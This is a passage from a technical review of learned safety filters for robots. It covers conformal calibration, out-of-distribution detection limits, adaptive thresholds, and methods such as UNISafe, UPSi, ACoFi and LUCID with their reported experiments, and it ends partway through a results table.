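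On new test data, a filter that used the planner's own latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The bound is an average over all hazards, and most of them involved only the walls, so the average stayed low despite the filter's poor performance near the block. Someone who wants a guarantee for a particular kind of hazard, such as a collision with a person, would have to calibrate separately on recordings of that kind.

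Calibrating on hazards therefore gives the guarantee that matters more for safety, but only for hazards like the recorded ones. A new kind of failure is not exchangeable with those hazards, so the guarantee does not cover it. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover it either, because that guarantee applies only to familiar trajectories.

### Whether any detector can guarantee to catch the unfamiliar

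This gap exists partly because there is a limit to what any method can learn from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study detectors trained only on familiar examples. They prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no learning method can approach the lowest achievable error for every combination of the two under consideration, however much the training data grow. For example, a photograph of a road with invisible ice can be identical to one of a dry road, so a detector that receives only the photograph cannot tell them apart.

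Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. They show that it is learnable under further conditions, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify extra assumptions that are sufficient to make OOD detection learnable. For example, recordings of a car braking from 10 m/s and from 12 m/s don't show whether 11 m/s is familiar, and recording more speeds always leaves gaps between them. But if unfamiliar speeds are always more than 0.5 m/s away from familiar ones, a detector can safely accept everything from 9.5 to 10.5 m/s and from 11.5 to 12.5 m/s, and refuse the rest. It never accepts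 an unfamiliar speed, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as recordings fill the gaps.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works in general when such a minimum distance exists, and they prove a similar result for inputs that do not overlap and whose probabilities vary smoothly. Even then, nobody can say in advance how many recordings are enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size.

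These results cover worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties. There is less reason to rely on this with a latent safety filter. Nobody knows the minimum distance in a 1,536-dimensional latent space, and an encoder that represents an unseen maze as a familiar one may reduce that distance almost to zero.

### Thresholds that adapt during operation

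Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after every step, for data that change over time in unknown ways. Cao and Bansal apply it to a world model's prediction error, the gap between the predicted latent state and the observed one. Before each step, the method sets a radius from past errors. The step is a miss if the new error exceeds the radius and a hit otherwise.

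The radius covers a share 1 − α_t of past errors, where the level α_t changes according to

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. If the level is 0.20, a miss lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, so the next radius covers 84% of past errors instead of 80%. A hit raises the level to 0.21, and the radius shrinks slightly. Four hits cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only if one step in five is a miss.

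The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If the level drops below 0, the radius becomes infinite and no further miss is possible. If it rises above 1, every step counts as a miss. The level therefore never leaves the range from −λ to 1 + λ. After T steps it has moved by λ times the difference between the expected and the actual number of misses, and this movement cannot be larger than the range allows. Dividing by Tλ gives, for a level that starts at α,

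|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

With these settings and 200 steps, the bound is 0.85/10 = 0.085, so between 23 and 57 steps are misses. The bound requires no assumptions about the data.

The bound covers only the long-run average miss rate, so many misses can still happen in a row. Suppose a model predicts a car's motion unusually well for 40 steps, so that every step is a hit. The level climbs from 0.20 to 0.60, and the radius now covers only 40% of past errors. If the car then reaches ice, 15 steps in a row can be misses before the level falls to zero. On a robot that takes 15 steps a second, this lasts a full second.

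A smaller step size makes the level steadier but weakens the bound. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of λ = 0.005 and an error target of 0.1 to predict how much share prices would fluctuate from day to day. During the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive level kept errors close to the target for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while a fixed level did not. After 200 days, however, the bound with these settings is ±0.905, which is too wide to be informative. It becomes useful only over thousands of days, and a robot's task may last less than a minute. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), derives bounds for shorter periods, but it needs assumptions about how the scores are distributed to turn them into statements about the error level.

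The adaptive method also needs feedback after every step on whether it was wrong. Prediction errors are easy to check against the next image, but a missed hazard would be discovered only when it caused an accident.

Cao and Bansal put an upper limit on the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that match no real situation. As a result, some errors that would have stayed within the radius now exceed it. To bound these extra misses, they calibrate the limit on whole trajectories, which brings back the assumption of exchangeability. Their theorem adds the two miss rates and the finite-time term. In their experiments on a real robot arm, the target was 0.2, and both trajectory-level error levels were 0.25. After 200 steps, the theorem gives a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.085 = 53.5% of steps. The method may do much better in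 practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### How filtering changes the data

A safety filter changes the behaviour it monitors, which can break exchangeability. Calibration recordings usually show a person or a task policy doing the job. An active filter adds motion from the safety policy, which might pull a gripper away from a tower at an angle that no recording contains. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their theorem can fail if the calibration set lacks recovery actions. Exchangeability is then least likely to hold just after an intervention, when the robot is probably close to danger.

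To fix this, the designer would have to record calibration runs with the filter switched on, because more data of the same kind would not help. But each new threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the runs again, so the designer would have to repeat the calibration until the threshold stopped changing.

The maze calibration has a related weakness, because its hazards come from random pushes but the filter has to evaluate actions proposed by a planner. A planner that searches for fast routes may favour actions close to walls, where hazards are harder to recognise. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work.

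UNISafe calibrates its threshold on recordings of real motion, but during training it applies that threshold to decide which imagined steps count as unfamiliar. Disagreement can fall as an imagined future drifts towards familiar latent states, so a threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate on recordings may be too high for imagined futures.

Ordinary changes over time can have the same effect, even without a filter. The study of two-armed robots lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware and sensors as reasons its guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on some tasks and applies the threshold to others. It calls exchangeability approximate in this case and supports this by showing that successful runs have similar scores in both groups. This check is useful, but it only covers changes that have already been recorded.

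### From one component to the whole system

Seo and colleagues describe their guarantee as component-level because it covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps. A robot that takes only familiar steps can still fail, because the world model may predict a step badly, the failure classifier may mislabel the result, or the safety policy may choose a poor action. Any of these errors can occur without raising the uncertainty score.

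UNISafe halts when even the safety policy's action scores above the threshold. This rule uses the same score and threshold as the filter, so it cannot help in a case like the fast patch, where the score stays low.

The bound for the maze comes closer to covering the whole system. Mootz and colleagues assume that the backup action, braking, always keeps a recoverable ball recoverable. Under that assumption, a proposed action takes the ball out of the recoverable states with probability at most β. But this bound covers only a single step. If a task policy proposes 50 hazards during a run and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

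Bounding the failure rate of the complete system requires running it and counting failures. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent runs without a failure would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, provided later runs take place under the same conditions.

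## Treating unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid

An alarm that goes off when the next step is unfamiliar can come too late. Suppose all of a car's recorded driving is on tarmac, and the car approaches the edge of the tarmac at 10 m/s. A monitor that checks only the next tenth of a second raises its alarm 1 m before the edge. The car needs 10 m to stop on tarmac, so even if it brakes fully at once, it stops about 9 m past the edge. This assumes the brakes work as well off the tarmac, and no recording shows whether they do.

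To stay on familiar ground, the car has to brake 10 m before the line, while its next step is still familiar. This problem has the same form as avoiding a wall. The ground past the line is the failure set, and at this speed the last 10 m before it are part of the unsafe set. Seo and colleagues built UNISafe on this parallel. It treats unfamiliar steps as failures and uses the safety Bellman equation to find where the robot has to turn back.

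### How UNISafe extends the safety value

UNISafe attaches a number u to each latent state z. This is the ensemble's disagreement about the step that led there, measured by the Jensen-Rényi divergence. The margin of the extended state is

l(z, u) = min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the calibrated threshold and κ is a positive constant. The first term is negative when the classifier recognises a labelled failure, and the second is negative when the step was unfamiliar. The minimum is negative in either case, so the new failure set contains both. Reinforcement learning then solves the same discounted Bellman equation as before, using this margin.

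With this change, the right turn in the earlier obstacle example no longer appears safe. Braking had a value of −2, turning left −1, and turning right into unrecorded territory a false +4. Suppose ε is 0.4, κ is 10 and the right turn has u = 0.9. The second term is then 10 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −5, so the right turn's value is at most −5. The highest value is now −1, so the filter correctly classes the state as unsafe. The false +4 also no longer raises the values of earlier states, so the filter can intervene while braking still works.

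The size of κ affects what the robot does when every option is bad. With κ = 1, the right turn would be worth −0.5, the highest of the three values, so the safety policy would now turn right, although the state would still count as unsafe. A large κ makes the robot prefer a known failure to an unknown outcome, and a small κ makes it prefer the unknown outcome. Seo and colleagues describe an implementation that gives every step above the threshold the same penalty, −κ, whether the step is slightly or very unfamiliar.

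The filter rejects the task policy's action if the ensemble's score for it exceeds ε, or if the value of the predicted next state is no higher than the small threshold δ. The first check is the ordinary alarm for unfamiliar actions. The second catches familiar actions after which the robot could no longer avoid a failure or an unfamiliar step, and it is the check that makes the car brake at 10 m. When the filter rejects an action, the safety policy takes over. It learned from the same margins, so it tries to keep the robot within the data as well as away from known failures.

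### Earlier filters based on familiarity

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, had already combined familiarity with long-term planning. Their aim was to keep a learned controller where its predictions are reliable, and they measured familiarity by density. Let P(s, a) be how common the state s and action a are together in the training data. The model gives each pair the value

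G(s, a) = min over later actions of (max over time of −log P)

The rarer a pair, the higher its −log P. G is therefore the −log P of the rarest pair the system will encounter if it avoids rare pairs as well as possible. With its sign flipped, G is a safety value whose margin is log P. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system will stay near a resting point.

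Kang and colleagues also show that a simple limit on P can fail even when the planner has a perfect model and looks several steps ahead. In a small version of their example, an agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and earns reward for moving right. The data are as follows:

- Single steps outwards from 0, 1 and 2 on the right, and from 0, −1 and −2 on the left, each make up 1/8 of the data.
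- Standing still at −3 makes up another 1/8.
- The last 1/8 consists of 100 different actions at 3, so each of them has a density of only 1/800.

A planner that looks three steps ahead and requires a density of at least 1/8 finds that three steps to the right are all allowed, so it moves to 1. The data contain no step back from there, so the agent must either take an unrecorded action or continue to 3, where every action is rare. The Lyapunov density model assigns 1/800 to the first step to the right and 1/8 to the first step to the left, so under the same limit the agent goes left, where it can stand still at −3 indefinitely. Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any planning horizon there are datasets in which the agent is forced to take rare or unrecorded actions just beyond it.

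If G is exact, an agent that keeps to this limit can stay within the data forever. A learned G gives a weaker guarantee, especially with a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a density limit of 0.1, the bound drops to about 0.001 after ten steps, even without learning errors.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. In all three, a planner constrained by G earned more reward than one constrained by density or by ensemble variance, each at its best threshold. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the two simpler constraints didn't account for anything beyond that step. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also set a low density by hand for the moments where an episode ended early, so these two tests did not rely on familiarity alone. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold,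 hopped to its target with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to camera images, using only safe demonstrations. They trained a function B to be positive on the demonstrations and negative elsewhere. Because they had no examples of failure, they generated their own negative examples. They first trained a network to predict which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. They then drew random actions, kept those the network rated as unlikely, and used the states predicted to follow one step later as negative examples.

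The filter also limits how fast B may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. At each step, the filter executes whichever action within this limit is closest to the task policy's, so it makes small corrections instead of switching abruptly to another controller.

In two simulations of 20 runs each, the filter cut the time a robot in a room spent in collision or out of bounds from 46.72% to 0.28%, and the time a car in a corridor spent in collision from 81.00% to 1.56%. A filter that limited ensemble variance reduced these figures only to 42.88% and 78.60% at its best thresholds. The comparison is not entirely fair to the ensemble, because its filter let the original action through whenever none of 200 random alternatives passed. Castañeda and colleagues note that their training enforces the conditions on B only at a finite set of points, so nothing guarantees that the system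 will stay within the data.

A filter trained only on safe demonstrations must learn about every danger indirectly, even failures that someone has recorded and could label. UNISafe learns those failures from labels and relies on its uncertainty estimate, u, for the rest.

### Tests on a simulated car

To test uncertainty on its own, Seo and colleagues had the simulated car drive at a constant 1 m/s and counted it as failing if it strayed more than 0.6 m to either side of a central line. None of the 1,000 training trajectories strays that far, so the classifier has no failures to learn from, and the filter has to detect the danger from the uncertainty score.

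This car's motion is simple enough that the researchers could compute the true safety values on a grid and check the learned values against them. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. They also let each safety policy drive and counted the runs that stayed safe.

| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Safe runs |
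|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Total variance | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Density of state and action | 0.92 | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 0.77 | 64.0% |

The density of the state alone did worst, as expected when a world model turns unfamiliar situations into ordinary latent states. The other three signals had almost the same balanced accuracy as one another, but the safety policy based on the density of state and action drove much less safely. One likely reason is that a few wrongly high values can make a safety policy choose unsafe actions even when most states are classified correctly.

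The threshold mattered more than the choice between the best signals. For this car, a threshold that was too loose reduced accuracy more than one that was too strict. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the balanced accuracy to 0.71, and the filter then recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the balanced accuracy to 0.90 and mainly caused the filter to reject more safe states.

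In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed out of the unsafe set and 50 random ones, and included a few crashes. LatentSafe, the filter without the uncertainty term, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, LatentSafe's safety policy stayed safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe's in 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, LatentSafe did slightly better, at 98% against 97%.

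UNISafe's advantage also depended on how well the data covered the failures. Without random trajectories, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 0.97. A designer who can safely record enough failures may gain little from the uncertainty term, at least on a task this simple.

### Tests with blocks

The next test used a simulated robot arm, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories from the task policy. Seo and colleagues then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions. A run counts as incomplete if time runs out before the arm succeeds or fails.

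| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. This is true if its variants count as UNISafe, but the version they recommend, which uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, failed slightly more often than the one that uses total variance. The difference was two percentage points over 1,000 starts, which could be due to chance. The recommended version left 8% of runs incomplete, compared with 28% for the other, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Incomplete runs matter because an arm that never moved would never topple the stack. The recommended version is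 better because it avoided almost as many failures and finished far more often.

Compared with LatentSafe, UNISafe reduced failures by ten percentage points but increased successes by only four. Most of the remaining runs ended incomplete. Its success rate was almost the same as that of the filter trained only on successes, which failed more often. The success-only filter was trained on 1,500 trajectories, half as many as the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labelled failures helped.

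UNISafe helped more when the task policy was weaker. A diffusion policy trained on 200 safe trajectories failed in 44% of runs without a filter. LatentSafe increased this to 51%, while UNISafe reduced it to 15%, with 28% of runs incomplete. When the blocks' size, weight and friction also varied, the failure rates were 58% without a filter, 62% with LatentSafe and 31% with UNISafe. A filter can therefore cause more failures than it prevents if its safety policy learned from imagined escapes that would not work in reality. In one example from the harder setting, LatentSafe intervened too late and then made an abrupt movement that caused the failure.

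Seo and colleagues also tested whether the task policy could learn to avoid uncertainty by itself. They used LOMPO, which trains a policy on recorded data and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its reward. This policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. LOMPO sums rewards over time, so later gains can cancel a penalty. UNISafe instead takes the minimum over time, which later gains cannot raise.

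Another alternative is to lower the values of all actions that are rare in the data, without estimating uncertainty. Seo and colleagues adapted two such methods, CQL and COMBO, and found failure rates of 33% and 41%. With the lowered values, zero also no longer marks the edge of the unsafe set, so the researchers had to choose a new threshold from held-out data.

For the Jenga test, the researchers used a real Franka arm and trained the filter on 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. A person steering the arm could tilt and pull the target block freely, and UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions and LatentSafe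 8%, even though the researchers had set LatentSafe's threshold δ higher, at 0.2 instead of 0.05, to compensate for its inflated values.

This is the largest improvement in the paper, but the test was narrow. Every replayed sequence was a failure, so the figures do not show how often the filter would disrupt good play. Unlike a person, a replay also cannot react when the filter moves the gripper. The blocks were always arranged the same way. The training data already included 90 failures, so the result does not separate new kinds of collapse from familiar ones.

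### When unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

UNISafe assumes that a robot should avoid whatever its model cannot predict. The main argument is that a positive safety value is weak evidence of safety where the model has no data, and that a delay usually does less harm than an accident. This argument is strong for a robot arm next to a wooden tower, because the arm can stop at almost any time, but weaker for a car in fast traffic, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

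The assumption can also make a robot avoid harmless situations. In Seo and colleagues' obstacle test, a car that successfully avoided the obstacle could drive out of the recorded area into places that were safe but unfamiliar, and UNISafe would have penalised it. The researchers therefore used the simulator's record of the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside a box around the obstacle. To do the same on a real robot, someone would have to know in advance which unfamiliar places are safe.

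The same problem can arise in an emergency. Suppose the right turn in the earlier example really was a way out, but nobody had recorded it. UNISafe would still value it at −5 and turn left into the obstacle. The uncertainty score alone can't distinguish a real escape from a falsely predicted one, so the filter rejects both. Emergencies often call for manoeuvres that rarely appear in recordings, such as a hard swerve. More varied recordings would reduce this problem, and Seo and colleagues expect that they would also let the Jenga robot handle differently arranged towers.

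Familiar situations can be dangerous too. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can be wrong even about inputs that resemble its training data. A correct prediction can also lead to harm if nobody has labelled the outcome as a failure. If many recordings show objects being pushed off a table, the model learns to predict this well and u stays low, so only a label would make the filter intervene. When a filter learns only from safe demonstrations, the people who recorded them decide what counts as safe. If they regularly passed very close to a bystander, the filter would treat that as normal.

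*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user supply a missing label after training. The user shows the filter a picture of what to avoid, and the margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to that picture. During training, any image from the recordings can serve as the constraint, so one filter can handle many constraints. Raw latent similarity was a poor guide to danger, so the researchers trained another network to pick out the relevant features. Without that network, balanced accuracy on a simulated car fell from 0.942 to 0.755. On a real arm sweeping small objects across a table, the filter recognised a forbidden area between two others, while three filters with fixed constraints missed it. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles images from the world model's training, so the method helps with familiar situations that lack a label, but unfamiliar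 ones still need a measure such as u.

Seo and colleagues list further limits of UNISafe. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction occurs during operation. It also handles chance poorly, because the Bellman equation averages over the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose the data show that pulling a certain block leaves the tower standing nine times out of ten, with a value of +2, and topples it once, with a value of −3. The average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = +1.5, so the filter approves the pull. The uncertainty score does not prevent this, because the Jensen-Rényi divergence is designed to exclude variation that comes from chance. A well-documented 10% risk of collapse can therefore pass both of UNISafe's checks. Seo and colleagues suggest extending the method to prepare for the worst outcomes the world model predicts.

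## Planning for the worst outcome the evidence allows

UNISafe would approve pulling a block that topples the tower one time in ten, because the average outcome is good. A filter that judged the pull by its worst outcome would value it at −3 and refuse. It cannot consider every conceivable outcome, though, or no action near a tower would ever pass. It needs a set of outcomes that the evidence does not rule out, and it accepts an action only if the worst outcome in that set is safe. The Bellman equation becomes

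V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of (min over z' in the set of V(z'))}

The set of possible outcomes must be large enough to include any accident that could happen, but small enough that the robot can still move. UNISafe is designed to keep the robot out of unfamiliar situations, while a worst-case filter can let it enter one if every outcome in the set is safe. Four designs published in 2026 build the set in different ways.

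### A tube around the planned path

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that protects a reinforcement learning program while it explores. UPSi works with measured positions and speeds instead of camera images. At every step, it searches for safe plans several steps long and picks the one whose first action is closest to the action the program proposed. It executes that first action and then plans again.

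Around each plan, UPSi computes a tube that should contain every state the system could reach. The tube must avoid all forbidden states and end in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely. It must also stay where the model is certain, which UPSi measures by the ratio

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the members' means)

In the earlier example of two ensemble members whose means are 4 apart, the variance of the means is 4. If σ is 1, the ratio is 1/5 = 0.2, and if σ is 4, it is 16/20 = 0.8. UPSi averages this ratio over the state's dimensions and requires the average to be at least 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the task. Like the Jensen-Rényi divergence, the ratio measures disagreement relative to noise, so it has the same weakness when the members overestimate the noise in unfamiliar states.

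In one dimension, the tube's half-width r grows according to

r' = |F| r + w + e

where w is the largest possible noise in one step, F is the factor by which the system stretches or shrinks a deviation, and e is a bound on the error from treating curved dynamics as straight. With w = 0.1 m, F = 1 and e = 0, the tube reaches ±1 m after ten steps. A feedback controller that corrects a fifth of every deviation reduces F to 0.8, and the half-width then never exceeds 0.5 m. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove by induction that the tube contains every reachable state, because any state inside it, combined with any permitted noise, leads to a state inside the next part of the tube.

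The method relies on several assumptions:

- An initial controller already keeps the system safe in some region, and its data make the model certain there.
- Where the model is certain, its average prediction has no bias and it does not underestimate the noise.
- More data never makes the noise estimate worse or the certain region smaller.
- The noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, with known constants.

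The most questionable assumption is that a model has no bias when its uncertainty is low. Berger and colleagues found that ensembles can agree on wrong predictions of latent states, though this was less of a problem with joint positions and speeds, the kind of data UPSi uses.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the proof by simulating a pole balancing on a cart 100,000 times, and the tube contained the trajectories. For this test they supplied the constants, which a designer often doesn't know. The learning experiments used a simpler tube that adds variances instead of widths. In the example above, its half-width after ten steps would be 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 m, instead of 1 m. The researchers also left out the feedback controller and let the search break constraints with a large penalty. For a simulated drone, they scaled the tube to hold only 40% of the predicted distribution, which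 is far from a worst case. They acknowledge that their simplifications break the formal guarantee.

Even so, UPSi broke fewer safety constraints than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter, and the task policy learned about as well as it did without a filter. With the cart and pole, XMPSC found no valid plan in 7.15% of training steps, and UPSi found none in 0.75%. When UPSi finds no plan, it continues with the last valid one, and when that runs out it lets the task policy's action through. In evaluation, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, although many of the changes may have been small. Each search for a plan took 0.04 to 0.10 seconds for a pendulum and 10 to 26 seconds for the drone, so for now the drone version can only work in a simulator that pauses during each search.

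### Raising the threshold when safety values prove wrong

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) leaves the trained filter as it is and changes the threshold during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), who describe it in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the filter's own mistakes as evidence. Before an action, the filter estimates its safety value, Q. After the action, the next camera image allows a second estimate, R, from the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation. The error score is

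max(Q − R, 0)

If the filter valued an action at +2.0 and the next image gives +1.4, the score is 0.6. If the next image gives +2.5, the score is zero, because only overestimates are dangerous.

Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into an allowance q for the next error. The filter accepts the task policy's action only if its value exceeds

q + γδ + (1 − γ) l(z)

With q = 0.6, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and a current margin of 3, an action must have a value above about 0.73. If the filter has missed too often, q becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over.

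In the long run, the safety value falls below its predicted lower bound on at most a chosen share of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee because it limits how often errors occur over the long run but does not rule out any particular error. The guarantee also applies to the value the network computes, which may differ from the true value. They assume only that the safety policy is the safest one available, not that it is actually safe.

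The experiments also measure safety by the learned value. In one, a simulated car drove to successive goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. Without a filter, the car spent 287 steps in states with a negative learned value and reached 5.9 goals on average. A fixed threshold reduced these figures to 140 steps and 1.2 goals. ACoFi reduced the unsafe steps further, to between 20 and 54 depending on the target error rate, and reached 0.8 to 1.3 goals. Both filters therefore made the car reach far fewer goals than it did without one. The step counts record states that the value function rated unsafe, not collisions, so they may be wrong if the value function misjudged a state.

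The error score has the same problem. Q and R both come from one value function, so they can agree and still be wrong. A filter can detect this only by comparing its predictions with something outside the value function.

### Searching around the prediction

Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference to set a radius based on the gap between the predicted and observed latent states. Their filter then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of its next prediction, instead of the safety value of the prediction itself.

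Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The filter requires a value above 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.35, so the action passes. If recent errors have increased the radius to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05, so the safety policy takes over.

A latent state has too many dimensions for the filter to check every point in the ball, so it uses projected gradient descent. This takes small steps in the direction that lowers the value and moves back to the ball's surface whenever a step goes outside the ball. The search may miss the lowest point. It also relies on a value function that was trained using the same faulty world model, so the method helps only if the value function assigns a low value to a dangerous state near the prediction. The radius starts at its calibrated upper limit, before the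 filter has any prediction errors to adjust it with, and shrinks if the predictions prove accurate.

Cao and Bansal test their filter on a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the run they examine, the car enters the patch at the tenth step. UNISafe's ensemble score hardly changes, and a map of the score over many positions and headings shows no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the road. ACoFi's score stays at zero for several steps because each new estimate makes the car look at least as safe as the one before. UNISafe, ACoFi and LatentSafe all let the car collide. The prediction error rises sharply as soon as the car enters the patch, and Cao and Bansal's filter steers the car away in time.

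### Moving a globe and throwing a tomato

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure, and the task policy was a diffusion policy. The world model made consequential errors even under familiar conditions. In one run, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The new filter intervened earlier, and the worst latent state it had found decoded to an image of the vase toppling.

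Under these familiar conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. The researchers then made the world model less reliable by changing the time each predicted step covers from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, and by giving the model images up to four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but its uncertainty score crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

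Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe stalled because this task has more complex images, actions and contacts than the car task, which makes the ensemble's predictions more likely to disagree. Their own filter also left more runs incomplete after the changes. It moved the arm back from the vase, but the diffusion policy had never learned to resume from there. They argue that an incomplete run is better than a failure, because the vase is still standing and the robot can try again.

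On a real Franka arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and any other landing place counted as a failure. The training data were 350 successful and 150 failed trajectories from a person steering the arm. The researchers then replayed recorded action sequences under three conditions:

- In the familiar condition, the recordings resembled the training data.
- In the forceful condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan.
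- In the stale condition, the filter received images that were ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second.

For each condition, they replayed 20 sequences that had failed and 20 that had succeeded. With three conditions and four filters, this gives 480 runs. All the filters rescued many of the failed sequences in the familiar condition. In the forceful condition, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the new filter and UNISafe both did well. With stale images, the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer sequences than the new one, but that condition had only 20 failed sequences, so the difference is at most ten.

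Because the arm followed a recording, UNISafe could not get stuck as it had in the simulation. The replays therefore measured how well it prevented failures, but not how much work it would leave unfinished. Cao and Bansal suggest that the stale images looked familiar, so there was little to make the ensemble's predictions diverge. But the images did not match the model's predictions throughout the run.

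Searching for the worst latent state makes the filter slower. The filter took an average of 39.6 ms per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17.2 to 18.1 ms for the other three filters. At 15 steps per second, the robot has 66.7 ms for each step, so all four were fast enough. At 30 steps per second, it would have 33.3 ms, and the new filter would be too slow on the same hardware.

### An adversary limited to plausible outcomes

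A filter can also search for bad outcomes during training. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train a second network, the adversary, to change the world model's predictions so that they are as dangerous as possible. The safety policy learns to stay safe despite these changes. Their method, LUCID, needs no search during operation because the learned safety value already accounts for the adversary.

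The adversary has to stay close to the original prediction. LUCID measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the world model also minimises during training. For the block that topples the tower one time in ten, raising the probability of collapse to 50% takes a divergence of about 0.5 and lowers the value of the pull from +1.5 to −0.5. Making the collapse certain takes a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, and lowers the value to −3. LUCID sets the limit on divergence by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories, so that the limit covers the differences between prediction and observation that occur in familiar runs.

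The adversary must also avoid latent states that a separate density model identifies as unfamiliar. Without this limit, the adversary could produce accidents that no real action would cause. LUCID therefore excludes unfamiliar predictions from the worst case, whereas UNISafe treats them as failures. As a result, LUCID protects against bad luck and hidden conditions, such as an oily surface, but not against kinds of failure missing from the data. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the adversary cannot produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

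One test of LUCID used a simulated car whose steering command randomly changed sign. The car failed in 11.4% of runs with a filter based on average outcomes and in 3.8% with LUCID. When random shifts in position replaced the steering errors, the failure rates were 21.8% and 2.1%. Without the ban on unfamiliar states, the filter wrongly classified 38% of safe states as unsafe in the steering test and 76% in the position test, compared with 4% and 2% with the ban.

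In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. The simulation used two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a diffusion policy. Each rate comes from 2,000 runs.

| Filter | Success / failure, reinforcement learning | Success / failure, diffusion policy |
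|---|---|---|
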